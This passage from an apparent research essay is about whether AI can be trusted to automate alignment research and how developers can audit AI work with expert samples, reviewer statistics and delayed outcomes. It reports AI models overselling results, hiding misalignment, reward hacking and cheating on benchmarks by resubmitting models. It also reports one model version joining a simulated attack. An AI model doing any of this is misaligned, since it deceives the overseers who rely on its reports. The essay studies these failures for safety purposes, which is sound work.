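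Bayesian belief networks, which safety engineers use to map how uncertain claims depend on one another, might help. A developer could also base its assessment on a few important papers, which would leave fewer connections to work out. But if an agent chooses the papers, the developer has to trust the agent's judgement about which ones matter.

### Why corrections may come too late

Science has often recovered from mistakes like these. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the luminiferous aether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity eventually led physicists to abandon the idea. Bowkis and colleagues accept that repeated testing usually corrects bad judgement in physics, though it has worked less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify.

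They do not think alignment researchers can rely on this process. Physicists could be wrong about the aether for decades without endangering anyone, but a mistaken assessment might lead a developer to deploy a misaligned agent before anyone finds the mistake, and the result could be catastrophic.

This is a serious objection to iterative deployment, but how serious depends on what the model can do. OpenAI misjudged the GPT-4o update but could quickly reverse it. Bowkis and colleagues say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models' intentions appear in their written reasoning or their behavior is obviously deceptive. They worry that methods tested on these models will stop working once models exceed human ability.

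On this view, a developer can learn from mistaken assessments while the models are too weak to do irreversible damage. The developer needs to know when that period is ending, but would have to rely largely on the same kind of assessment to find out.

### Whether people can still check current models

Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, gives the clearest case that people can still do this checking in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, several months before the work by Bowkis and colleagues. He considers most current language models pretty well aligned. He argues that when people can read a record of what a model did and reliably tell whether it was bad, they can keep correcting the model until the problem goes away.

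Hubinger thinks current models are still simple enough that a person could understand everything in their records, though the records can be so long that another model's help is very useful. He says researchers have found real cases of models behaving well for the wrong reasons, but those models were easy to catch because they wrote down their misaligned reasoning and misbehaved in artificial scenarios.

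Hubinger is much less optimistic about the future. He expects people to lose this ability as models become smarter than they are, and he expects models to get better at hiding misalignment. His suggestions include interpretability, because he sees no fundamental reason why examining a model's thoughts must become harder as the model improves. He also wants more work on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately misalign in a known way so that they can test whether a method detects or fixes the problem. He supports using AI to automate alignment research, but he wants people to keep working on the hard problems themselves, partly so that they can tell how well the AI is doing.

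Hubinger therefore disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues mainly about the present. His claim is also about what people could understand if they looked, and much work goes unread. Greenblatt would not have discovered that his async conversion was unfinished if he hadn't checked. A developer might have the expertise to check any one of a thousand studies but only have time to check fifty.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites a 2026 report by Hubinger that Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in one version of a model. That version had shown a strong tendency to take part in a simulated attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem was visible in the simulation, which supports Hubinger's view that people can recognise misalignment when a test brings it out, but a developer that relied only on the automated evaluations would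 have missed it.

### What customers will pay to fix

AI developers have a strong commercial reason to fix overselling, as they do for any fault that customers notice. They also want models to help with capabilities research, and a model that exaggerates its results is less useful for that.

Greenblatt, in his Redwood Research essay, expects this incentive to solve much of the problem he observed. In April 2026 he gave about a 70 per cent chance that within a year the problem would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45 per cent chance that it would be virtually eliminated in that time. Both forecasts concern work like his own, with tasks that are as hard to check as his were and as close to the limit of the new models' ability as his were to the limit of the old ones'.

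But Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour is very likely to persist on the tasks that are hardest to check, where checking an answer may be almost as hard as producing it. Much safety research is this hard to check. It is also less profitable than software, so companies have less reason to collect the training data that would help.

Whether safety research benefits depends on how companies fix the problem. They could improve their training data for the tasks that matter to capabilities research, or get models to optimise easily measured goals so well that poor judgement elsewhere hardly matters. Greenblatt thinks neither would do much for research that is hard to check. Better ways for people to judge fairly checkable work would help with parts of safety research, but not enough for people to hand safety research over to AI. He thinks a general method for making good habits spread from checkable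 tasks to other tasks would mostly or fully solve the problem, provided the models weren't scheming.

The alternative is a future he calls "Slopolis", in which even very capable AIs do poor work that looks good wherever people can't easily check it. He now thinks this is the most likely situation around the time AI research becomes fully automated. He is a little more hopeful about this than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks people could probably notice what was happening. He is less sure they could fix it, and he thinks AI companies are biased against noticing it.

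In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), Joe Carlsmith makes a broader version of the commercial argument. He points out that companies will also need to evaluate AI work in biology, physics and other sciences, and that their methods might transfer to alignment. He also cautions that AI research might speed up dramatically before the other sciences have been automated, and that mistakes in those sciences may matter less. Moreover, a drug company learns from clinical trials whether its AI chose good drugs, so it can work out which ways of judging the AI's research were reliable, but an alignment researcher has no equally safe trial for a dangerous model.

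### Judging the researcher as well as the research

Carlsmith also describes how people might evaluate AI research without understanding all of it, by examining either the work or the process that produced it. For example, someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to check its contents or ask who wrote it and how. Most people who trust such a book rely mainly on its authors.

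Researchers often have good reason to believe that a human colleague is trying to do honest work, but they have less evidence of this for an AI. Carlsmith suggests gathering more evidence by studying how the AI behaves on tasks that people can check, and by looking at its internal workings, then predicting how it will behave on tasks they can't check.

He thinks this prediction will be more necessary for some kinds of research than for others. The easiest work to judge has a number that should go up, such as a benchmark score. What he calls normal science is harder to judge, because researchers have to interpret experiments, but they can test their interpretations with further ones. Much alignment research is like this, and people have a fairly good record of judging it. Their record is much weaker in conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, where they can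 do little except think and argue.

Carlsmith would therefore automate experimental alignment research first. AIs that were good at it could run many experiments on evaluation, to find out which methods help people recognise good work and when a model's behaviour on one kind of task predicts its behaviour on another. Developers could then use the best methods to automate conceptual research. He is cautiously optimistic that people could build an AI that matches top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

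The weak point is the overall safety assessment. Carlsmith says that assessing even this first AI researcher would be partly a conceptual project, because somebody has to combine different kinds of experimental evidence into an accurate judgement of risk. Bowkis and colleagues think people and AI will get this task wrong. Carlsmith expects the assessment to involve little enough conceptual work that people can do most of that work themselves. If he is wrong, they would need help from AI whose conceptual work they cannot yet judge.

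Bowkis and colleagues also doubt that a model's behaviour on one task is a safe guide to its behaviour on another. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it will learn to design a good one. The model might predict those results very accurately, but if the existing tests measure honesty badly, it has learned to predict the results of bad tests. To find out whether it can design a good test, the developer would need to recognise one, which was the original difficulty.

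### Automated researchers and ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports the most encouraging experiment so far. Automated researchers running on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to reduce one kind of failure in a small language model. The ten kinds included sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. Five agents worked on each kind in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, tested each method for about half an hour on a single processor, and shared their results.

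For each failure, the agents tried to raise their scores on three to five benchmarks without seeing the test questions. A method scored above zero only if it improved results on every benchmark, and Chen and colleagues rejected it if it clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. They then tested the methods on another benchmark that the agents did not know about. They also ran audits with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and applied the methods to larger models.

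For all ten failures, the method that did best on the agents' own benchmarks also improved results on the hidden one. The selected methods reduced bad behaviour in almost all the Petri audits and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one benchmark, their methods did not generalise, so the variety of measures seems to have mattered.

The methods also beat proposals from 28 experienced human researchers, each of whom had up to eight hours. Anthropic reports that on deception the automated researchers closed 85 per cent of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while the humans closed 20 per cent. The difference is less meaningful than it looks, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of about 150 noisy attempts. Chen and colleagues do not treat the results as a direct comparison.

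A monitor checked the records of all 1,601 methods for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the reported methods involved confirmed cheating. However, the agents were also Claude Opus 4.8. If that model doesn't recognise some kinds of cheating, the agents could have cheated in those ways without being counted in the 2.4 per cent.

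One further test was closer to the chain that Bowkis and colleagues describe. Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65 per cent on alignment in Petri audits, compared with 72 per cent for the released version. This is impressive, but the check was weaker than in the main experiment, where Petri was an independent test. Here, Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score itself.

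Chen and colleagues do not claim to have refuted Bowkis and colleagues. They chose these failures partly because benchmarks already existed, which made research on them safer to automate. They say their results may not apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that they did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The first version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version drops this wording and adds "Well-characterized" to the title. The change is sensible because people choose and build benchmarks and can leave out a failure they haven't recognised.

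Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to forecast such missing failures. It would be trained on earlier generations of models, using what developers knew about one to predict what went wrong in the next. This might well help with failures that developers eventually discovered. But the historical record contains only those failures, so the forecaster would have no examples of failures that nobody noticed.

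### What each side would have to show

Bowkis and colleagues would have to show that reviewers miss important errors more often in research done by AI than in comparable research done by humans. Examples of odd mistakes are not enough, because many mistakes don't affect whether a model seems safe. Researchers could give reviewers AI and human studies with known flaws, allow the same time for each, and compare how often the missed flaws made the final assessment too favourable.

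The concern about correlated errors is also testable. Suppose an automated researcher and its monitor each overlook 10 per cent of a set of known flaws. If their errors are independent, about 1 per cent of the flaws should be missed by both. If 8 per cent are missed by both, the monitor is catching only a fifth of the flaws that the researcher misses.

To support Hubinger's claim about the present, reviewers would have to find nearly all the serious flaws in current models' research in the time developers actually give them, and keep doing so as new models take on harder work. The commercial argument requires improvements on work that customers can judge to carry over to safety research. If false claims of success fell from 20 to 2 per cent in software but stayed at 20 per cent in research, commercial incentives would have improved the software without making the next safety assessment more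 reliable.

Carlsmith's approach requires evidence that an AI's behaviour on checkable research predicts its behaviour on research that people can't yet judge. Completed projects whose results the model hasn't seen could provide some of this evidence.

Chen and colleagues have shown that automated researchers can reduce a failure once someone has identified it and built several ways to measure it. A harder test would give the automated researchers a faulty model and ask them to find out what was wrong, without a description of the fault or a benchmark for it. The people running the test would know about the fault, perhaps because they had put it there, so they could tell whether the automated researchers had found it or had confidently fixed something else.

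## Expert audits kept out of training

Researchers who plant a fault in a model know what there is to find, but in ordinary use nobody knows which pieces of work are faulty, and complaints are a poor guide. A developer could use a held-out expert audit to estimate how much of the work has failed, including failures nobody complained about. Experts closely review a random sample of the model's work, and the developer never uses their verdicts to train the model or tune its graders.

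### How an audit would run

Suppose the company behind the lease chatbot audits each new version using a random sample of 400 pieces from all the work the model did in a month. If it sampled only work that users had complained about, it would learn about failures that users already notice, and the tenant's summary would never reach an expert.

A random sample consists mostly of everyday requests. If 1 per cent of a model's work is alignment research, a random sample of 400 items will include only about four pieces of it, so a developer worried about that research needs to sample it separately, also at random. Users must also agree to let someone read their work. Law firms with confidential documents may refuse, and auditors will then learn little about how well the model serves law firms.

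A property lawyer reviews each summary alongside the tenant's request and the whole lease, with no time limit. A lawyer with three minutes and no lease would probably approve the same summaries that tenants do.

The lawyers should not know which model wrote a summary, because they may check it less carefully if they have heard that the new version is excellent. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) describes this kind of blinding. Two of four raters, assigned in advance, scored each simulated consultation without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted it or what the other rater thought. Blinding doesn't always work, however. In *GDPval*, an OpenAI study that compares AI work with that of professionals, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) warn that their graders may have recognised some models by their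 style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

The company also needs to define failure before anyone starts reading. For a lease summary, it might count any missing or misstated deadline or duty as a failure. Without a shared definition, one lawyer may fail a summary for clumsy prose while another passes one that omits a deadline, and both may become stricter as they get used to better models. The company can check whether their standards have changed by mixing some of last year's summaries into this year's batch.

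The company then compares the experts' verdicts with the original ratings of the same work. In the invented example of repeated correction, about 105 failures per 1,000 pieces of work remained after three rounds, and evaluators reported about 16 of them. An audit of 400 pieces should therefore find about 42 failures, of which ordinary evaluators had reported only about six. Few users leave ratings, so the company may also have to show the sample to ordinary raters.

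The company keeps the verdicts out of training. A model trained on them would learn to satisfy property lawyers, even where they miss problems, so its score in the next audit could rise without the summaries getting better. Tuning the automated graders on the verdicts would have the same effect less directly, because the graders influence the model's training.

This rule is frustrating because the company ends up with 42 known failures that it can't train on. It can still warn the tenant about the renewal clause. It can also respond to the number of failures by delaying a release or hiring better raters, and it can have experts review a second sample that engineers are free to learn from. It should decide beforehand how many failures would stop a release. OpenAI let favourable ratings outweigh expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update.

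### How many items to review

In the invented example, the number of reports would barely be enough to tell a model that fails 105 times per 1,000 from one that fails 147 times.

If experts find a failure rate *p* in *n* independent items, the 95 per cent interval is roughly

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

With 100 items and a rate of 10.5 per cent, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.105 × 0.895/100), or about 6 percentage points. The interval runs from 4.5 to 16.5 per cent, so the true rate could easily be 14.7 per cent. Halving the margin to 3 points takes four times as many items. With 400 items, the interval runs from 7.5 to 13.5 per cent, which excludes 14.7.

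Even a sample of 400 items can be inconclusive by chance. If the true failure rate is 10.5 per cent, the sample might contain 12 per cent failures, and the interval would then extend past 15 per cent. Sampling error of this kind would stop the company from ruling out a rate of 14.7 per cent about a quarter of the time.

Comparing two audited models takes more items, because both scores are uncertain. If the old model scored 14.7 per cent and the new one 10.5, with 400 items each, the margin of error on the difference would be 4.6 points, slightly more than the 4.2-point difference. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement of this size, the company would need nearly 1,000 items from each model.

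The formula also assumes that items succeed or fail independently. Suppose the 400 items come from 100 customers, four from each, and a customer's four items always succeed or fail together. The company then has only 100 independent results, and its margin is back to 6 points. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, a result looked statistically significant (p = 0.017) when repeated runs on the same cases were counted as independent, but not after correcting for the grouping (p = 0.0625). Taking one item from each customer avoids the problem.

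### Estimating what the experts miss

All these calculations assume that experts catch every failure, which is optimistic. *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) reports that human inspections of software found a median of about 30 per cent of defects, with a range of 8.5 to 92.7 per cent.

If the lawyers caught every obvious failure but only half of the subtle ones, they would find about 60 failures per 1,000 where there are really 105, and about 80 where there are 147. The difference would shrink from 4.2 percentage points to about 2, which is less than the margin of error of about 2.3 points with 400 items, so the audit could no longer distinguish the two possibilities.

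To measure how many errors the lawyers miss, the company could take 50 summaries it knows to be correct, remove a deadline from each, and mix them into the sample. If the lawyers catch 40, their detection rate is about 80 per cent. An audit that found failures in 10.5 per cent of real summaries would then suggest a true rate of 10.5/0.8, or about 13 per cent. This correction adds uncertainty, because with only 50 planted errors the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 91 per cent.

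Experts also condemn good work. Let *d* be the share of bad work they reject and *f* the share of good work they reject. If the true failure rate is *t*, they will reject a share *a* = *dt* + *f*(1 − *t*) of everything, which rearranges to

*t* = (*a* − *f*)/(*d* − *f*)

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) applied to an automated judge known to make mistakes. If the lawyers catch 80 per cent of bad summaries and wrongly reject 3 per cent of good ones, the estimate falls from 13 per cent to (0.105 − 0.03)/(0.8 − 0.03), or 9.7 per cent. A small false-alarm rate matters this much because most of the summaries are good. The company should therefore include some untouched summaries it knows are correct, as well as the ones with planted errors.

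The quality of the correction depends on the planted errors. A missing deadline is easy to plant, but a subtly wrong assumption in a research plan is hard, and people can plant only the kinds of error they think of. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team prompt an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team, with AI help, tries to find them. The researchers would record which errors the second team missed and how serious they were. The agent would probably produce subtler errors than people would, but errors that a model hides on request may differ from those it makes unintentionally.

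**Two independent reviewers.** The company can also estimate what experts miss without planting anything. Two reviewers check the same batch of work separately. The first finds 30 flaws and the second finds 24, of which 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer therefore found 12 of the first reviewer's 30, or 40 per cent. If she also found 40 per cent of all the flaws, her 24 imply a total of 60:

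30 × 24/12 = 60

Together the reviewers found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different flaws, which leaves 18 that neither of them saw.

Ecologists use the same method to count animals. They mark some, release them and see how many of the marked animals turn up in a second catch. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections. According to *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017), the method requires the number of defects that each inspector alone found and the number that both found, and the inspectors must work independently. Two reviewers give only a rough answer. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness* (2014) puts the minimum for suitable estimates at four reviewers.

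Shared blind spots make the estimate too low. Suppose the batch contains 100 flaws, but 40 of them depend on a point of law that neither reviewer learned. If the first reviewer finds half of the other 60 and the second finds 40 per cent, they will again find 30 and 24, with 12 in common. The formula will again give 60, because it leaves out the 40 flaws that neither reviewer could find.

A milder form of the problem arises when some flaws are simply easier to see than others. Both reviewers find the easy ones, so their lists overlap more than chance would predict. If 18 flaws appeared on both lists instead of 12, the estimate would be 40 flaws in total, with only 4 unseen. (Reviewers with different specialities can have the opposite effect, because they find different flaws and the small overlap makes the total look too large.)

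Using two AI reviewers would be cheaper but would probably make the underestimate worse. Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism about 21 per cent of the time, pairs of human reviewers 3 per cent, and mixed pairs about 5 per cent. A mixed pair may therefore be a reasonable compromise, provided the AI reviewer doesn't share the weaknesses of the model under audit.

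### How far experts agree

The largest tests of whether experts reach the same verdict are the NeurIPS experiments of 2014 and 2021, in which the organisers sent about a tenth of the submitted papers to two committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 experiment, in which the committees did not know that another committee was reviewing the same papers.

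The committees disagreed about whether to accept 203 of the 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees that accepted the same share of papers at random would have disagreed on about 35 per cent. The results in 2014 were similar, with disagreements on 43 of 166 papers.

Many of these disagreements were about borderline papers. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the people in charge of the disputed papers what had happened, 48 per cent of the answers were that the paper could have gone either way. But sometimes one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other missed. In two cases both committees knew about a flaw but disagreed about whether it was fatal.

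Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, analysed the reviewers' scores from 2014. After adjusting for generous and harsh reviewers, they found that about half of the remaining variation came from opinions particular to one reviewer. Higher scores predicted more citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. This is mildly encouraging for audits, which look for poor work, although citations are a crude measure of quality.

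An audit should produce less disagreement than conference reviewing, because the experts apply a written definition of failure and don't have to judge whether the work is novel or exciting. The 2021 experiment shows what can happen without a clear definition. Reviewers could flag papers for ethical concerns but were unsure what to flag. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, with only 3 in common. The two-reviewer formula gives 23 × 22/3, or about 169 problem papers, four times as many as the two committees flagged between them. It is more likely that the committees had different ideas of what counted as a problem than that they missed so many. The estimate is also fragile, since one more shared paper would have cut it to about 127.

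Experts who judge AI work also disagree. In Patwardhan and colleagues' study, professionals from 44 occupations compared pieces of work without being told who had produced them, and agreed with one another 71 per cent of the time. When other experts re-rated tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human professional, they preferred GPT-5's version in 23 per cent of their ratings. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), a much smaller study, two experts rated the quality of AI-written analyses. Their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point difference between the two kinds of AI agent being compared.

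High rates of agreement can be misleading. Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists judge 2,960 criticisms of papers, some written by people and some by AI. Where two scientists judged the same criticism, they agreed 85.8 per cent of the time on whether it was correct. But most of the criticisms were correct, so two people who usually answered "correct" would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.28. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 80 per cent agreement. Kim and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which is more reliable when most answers are the same and came out at 0.82. The scientists agreed only 59.9 per cent of the time on whether a criticism was significant, which is closer to the judgement an auditor of research has to make.

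*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports a similar contrast. At least two of three experts gave the same answer to 92 per cent of multiple-choice questions about research papers, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was just 0.34.

Audit data are also lopsided, since most summaries pass. Two lawyers who each failed 10.5 per cent of the summaries at random, without reading them, would agree on about 81 per cent. A developer should therefore also report how often the experts agreed on the failures. If each lawyer fails 42 of the 400 summaries and they have only 20 failures in common, they agree on 89 per cent of the sample but on only 20 of the 64 summaries that at least one of them failed.

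### Existing audits and their cost

Some evaluations already have several features of a held-out audit. METR's study of maintainers was blind and accounted for their inconsistency, though the code came from a benchmark rather than real use.

GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues, is the closest OpenAI has come to the procedure. Its experts had an average of 14 years' experience and saw the request, any attached files and the unlabelled work. But other experts had written the tasks for the study, with clear instructions, so the results don't show how often the model fails on the vague requests people actually send. GDPval also measures whether a model's work is better than a professional's, not whether it has failed. When experts rated the severity of GPT-5's losses, about 29 per cent of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and the most common rating was "acceptable but subpar".

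On average, reviewing a piece of work in the study took 109 minutes and cost $86, based on the occupation's median wage. At that rate, audits of different sizes would cost roughly the following.

| Items reviewed | Margin around a 10.5% failure rate | Expert hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±6.0 points | 182 | $8,600 |
| 400 | ±3.0 points | 727 | $34,400 |
| 1,000 | ±1.9 points | 1,817 | $86,000 |

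A second reviewer for every item would double the hours and the cost. The actual cost would be higher still, because Patwardhan and colleagues recruited unusually experienced people, who earn more than the median. Research also takes longer to judge. Scientists in Kim and colleagues' study spent an average of more than four hours per paper just assessing other people's criticisms of it.

These sums are small for a company that trains frontier models. Finding the experts may be harder. An audit of 400 pieces of alignment research, with two reviewers per piece and a full working day per review, would take 800 working days from people who could otherwise be doing alignment research.

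### Choosing models by their audit scores

Developers will want to act on audit results. Patwardhan and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 lost to human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, so they prompted it to check its formatting carefully, which raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. This was a sensible way to improve the product, but an audit used this way is no longer held out. After enough changes of this kind, a better score may show only that the developer has learned what the graders dislike.

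Training on an audit is worse than using it to reject a model. *validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on the Alignment Forum, explains why with an example. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate models are aligned, and that a test passes 90 per cent of aligned models and 10 per cent of misaligned ones. It will pass 9 aligned models and 9 misaligned ones. A developer who discards every model that fails and starts again therefore has a 50 per cent chance of ending up with an aligned one.

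Suppose the developer trains models to pass the test, and a misaligned model needs only a tiny change to pass. Nearly every model will then pass, so the chance that a passing model is aligned returns to about 10 per cent. According to the post, this second figure is a guess about how training would behave, while the first follows from the assumptions.

Unlike in the example, real developers use the results of one attempt to choose the next. The post concedes that this can still overfit to the test, but considers the problem much smaller than with direct training. A commenter pointed out that the example also treats each attempt as an independent chance of success, whereas alignment may be easy enough that most methods work or so hard that almost none do. *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the post, rejects a sharp division between training and testing measures,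 but agrees that some are better held back, because what a developer leaves out of training determines what it can still measure.

An audit can lose its value when a company uses it to choose between models, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a company has ten candidate models, all with a true failure rate of 14.7 per cent, and audits 100 items from each. Chance alone will typically bring the lowest score down to about 9 per cent. If the company releases that model and announces its score, it will claim an improvement that never happened. Auditing a fresh sample from the chosen model would reveal the mistake.

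Auditing a fresh sample doesn't help if selection has favoured models whose failures experts can't see. Suppose two candidates each fail 147 times per 1,000, but experts would notice 120 of the first model's failures and only 90 of the second's. With 400 items from each, the second model will get the better score about nine times in ten. It will keep its advantage on new samples as long as the same kind of expert reviews them. If the company uses these scores to choose a model for every release, the audit will gradually develop the same weakness as user ratings.

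Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs* suggests using tests that take few resources for most day-to-day work, and more accurate, resource-intensive ones only occasionally. It also suggests checking for overfitting with a second set of tests whose errors are unlikely to match those of the first. For the lease chatbot, the company might use one panel of lawyers to choose between models, and occasionally have a different panel that works differently audit the chosen model. If the first panel's scores keep improving and the second panel's do not, the company has probably been selecting for flaws that the first panel misses.

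A developer can keep an audit useful for longer by consulting its results less often. An audit team that reports only whether a model has passed gives engineers much less to optimise against than one that sends them a list of faults every week.

### Work that experts cannot settle

A property lawyer with enough time can tell whether a summary omits a deadline, but for some other work, more time doesn't produce a reliable answer. Redwood Research gives philosophy and other conceptual work as examples, and warns that checking a long project of this kind might take people months or years.

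When experts disagree, the audit can at least show how much. Suppose two experts review 400 research plans. Both reject 42, both approve 300, and they disagree about the other 58. If the experts are right whenever they agree, the failure rate is between 10.5 per cent and 25 per cent. A larger sample won't narrow that range, because the range comes from the experts' disagreement. More reviewers would show how opinion divides on the 58 disputed plans, but the majority could be wrong.

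Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by counting their references, and so make consistent but incorrect decisions. Similarly, ten safety studies that share a mistaken theory would pass an audit if every available expert accepted the theory. A second reviewer would approve them too, and nobody would think to test reviewers by planting an error of that kind.

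## Tracking outcomes after work is accepted

A delayed outcome is a fact that emerges after work is accepted and shows whether the work was good, sometimes when reviewers could not tell. For example, a tenant whose lease summary left out the renewal clause learns about it when the lease renews, even if ten property lawyers approved the summary. A developer can use delayed outcomes to check its reviewers as well as its models.

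### Following up every item

The company behind the lease chatbot would first store each summary with its date, its rating and the model version that wrote it. Before any results came in, it would decide what counted as a failure and when to check, so that it couldn't later pick the measure that made the new model look best. It might count a summary as a failure if, within twelve months, the tenant missed a deadline that was in the lease but not in the summary.

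After twelve months, the company contacts every tenant in its sample, including those who were pleased with the summary. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 tenants miss a deadline because of the summary, and 10 of them complain. If the company followed up only on complaints, it would miss 90 of the 100 failures. Tenants who don't reply could also skew the results, because those who lost money may be more likely to reply. Repeatedly contacting 400 randomly chosen tenants is therefore probably more useful than sending one email to all 1,000.

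The company then compares the outcomes with the original ratings. Suppose 500 summaries had top ratings and 500 had middling ones. If 50 from each group failed, the ratings didn't help predict missed deadlines. If 20 of the top-rated summaries and 80 of the others failed, the ratings were useful, but raters had still given top ratings to 20 summaries that failed.

Bad work doesn't always have bad consequences. A tenant who wanted to stay another year loses nothing when the lease renews, so the company would record the faulty summary as a success.

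### Reverted changes

Software is a convenient place to try tracking outcomes because developers already record every change, who approved it and what happened to it later. If a change turns out badly, someone can revert it to restore the earlier code.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company was labelling about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

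Over the same period, human review became less common and less thorough. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share covered by automated reviewers rose from 19 to about 84 per cent. Acceptance therefore became weaker evidence of quality. The decline in human review may not be unique to this company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter, reports that human reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines on all types of change, whether or not AI wrote the code.

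Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, though their share should have risen if thinner review had let many more bad changes through. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer grew by a factor of 1.4, while all pull requests grew by a factor of 1.8. They also found that in the 7 and 14 days after merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.

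He and colleagues interpret this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. That seems right, but the result is weaker evidence against a slow or subtle drop. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change, and people at this company were reading less of the code. The measure also doesn't show whose work failed, because it counts the reverts that developers made, which may have undone a colleague's change.

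Growth in the number of merged changes can also make the revert rate look too low. Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes in January and 2,000 in July, and reverts 5 per cent of its changes exactly six months after merging them. In July it reverts 50 of January's changes. Dividing 50 by July's 2,000 changes gives 2.5 per cent, half the true rate. The team would avoid this error by tracking January's changes as a group and dividing their reverts by 1,000.

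A less reassuring figure from the company is that bug fixes per developer grew by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. He and his colleagues had no data from the company's bug tracker, so they couldn't tell whether developers were fixing old faults or new ones that AI had introduced.

### Later bugs and actual use

Counting bug fixes also requires care. *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) examined open-source projects before and after they adopted AI. Bug fixes made up a significantly larger share of commits (saved sets of changes) after adoption, mostly because the total number of commits had fallen. The number of issues that people labelled as bugs did not change meaningfully, so the larger share alone does not show that quality declined.

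Developers could also track how much of the code survives. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros et al., 2026) found that code written by AI agents has more churn than human-written code, meaning that developers later rewrite or delete more of it. Some of that churn presumably repairs mistakes, but developers also rewrite good code when their plans change.

An AI developer could also check whether anyone uses the finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

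Developers who adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made 180 per cent more commits, but worked on only 50 per cent more projects and published only 30 per cent more releases. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741 per cent, but pull requests by only 65 per cent and releases by 20 per cent.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to bottlenecks, since people still have to review changes, combine them and prepare a release. Good code can be delayed at these steps too, so these figures don't show that most of the extra code was bad.

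Demirer and colleagues also examined four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps had become more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four, and a growing share of them failed to reach a modest audience. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may not have found them yet. The researchers say they can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

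| Later fact | What it can reveal | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reverts the change | Faults serious enough to undo | Nobody notices the fault, or the team reverts sound work for another reason |
| Someone fixes a bug | Faults that users or developers run into | The bug may be older than the change, or people may simply be looking harder |
| Developers rewrite the code | Work that did not last | Plans change, and bad code can survive because nobody dares touch it |
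| People use the product | Whether the work was useful to anyone | Marketing, price and slow discovery also affect use |

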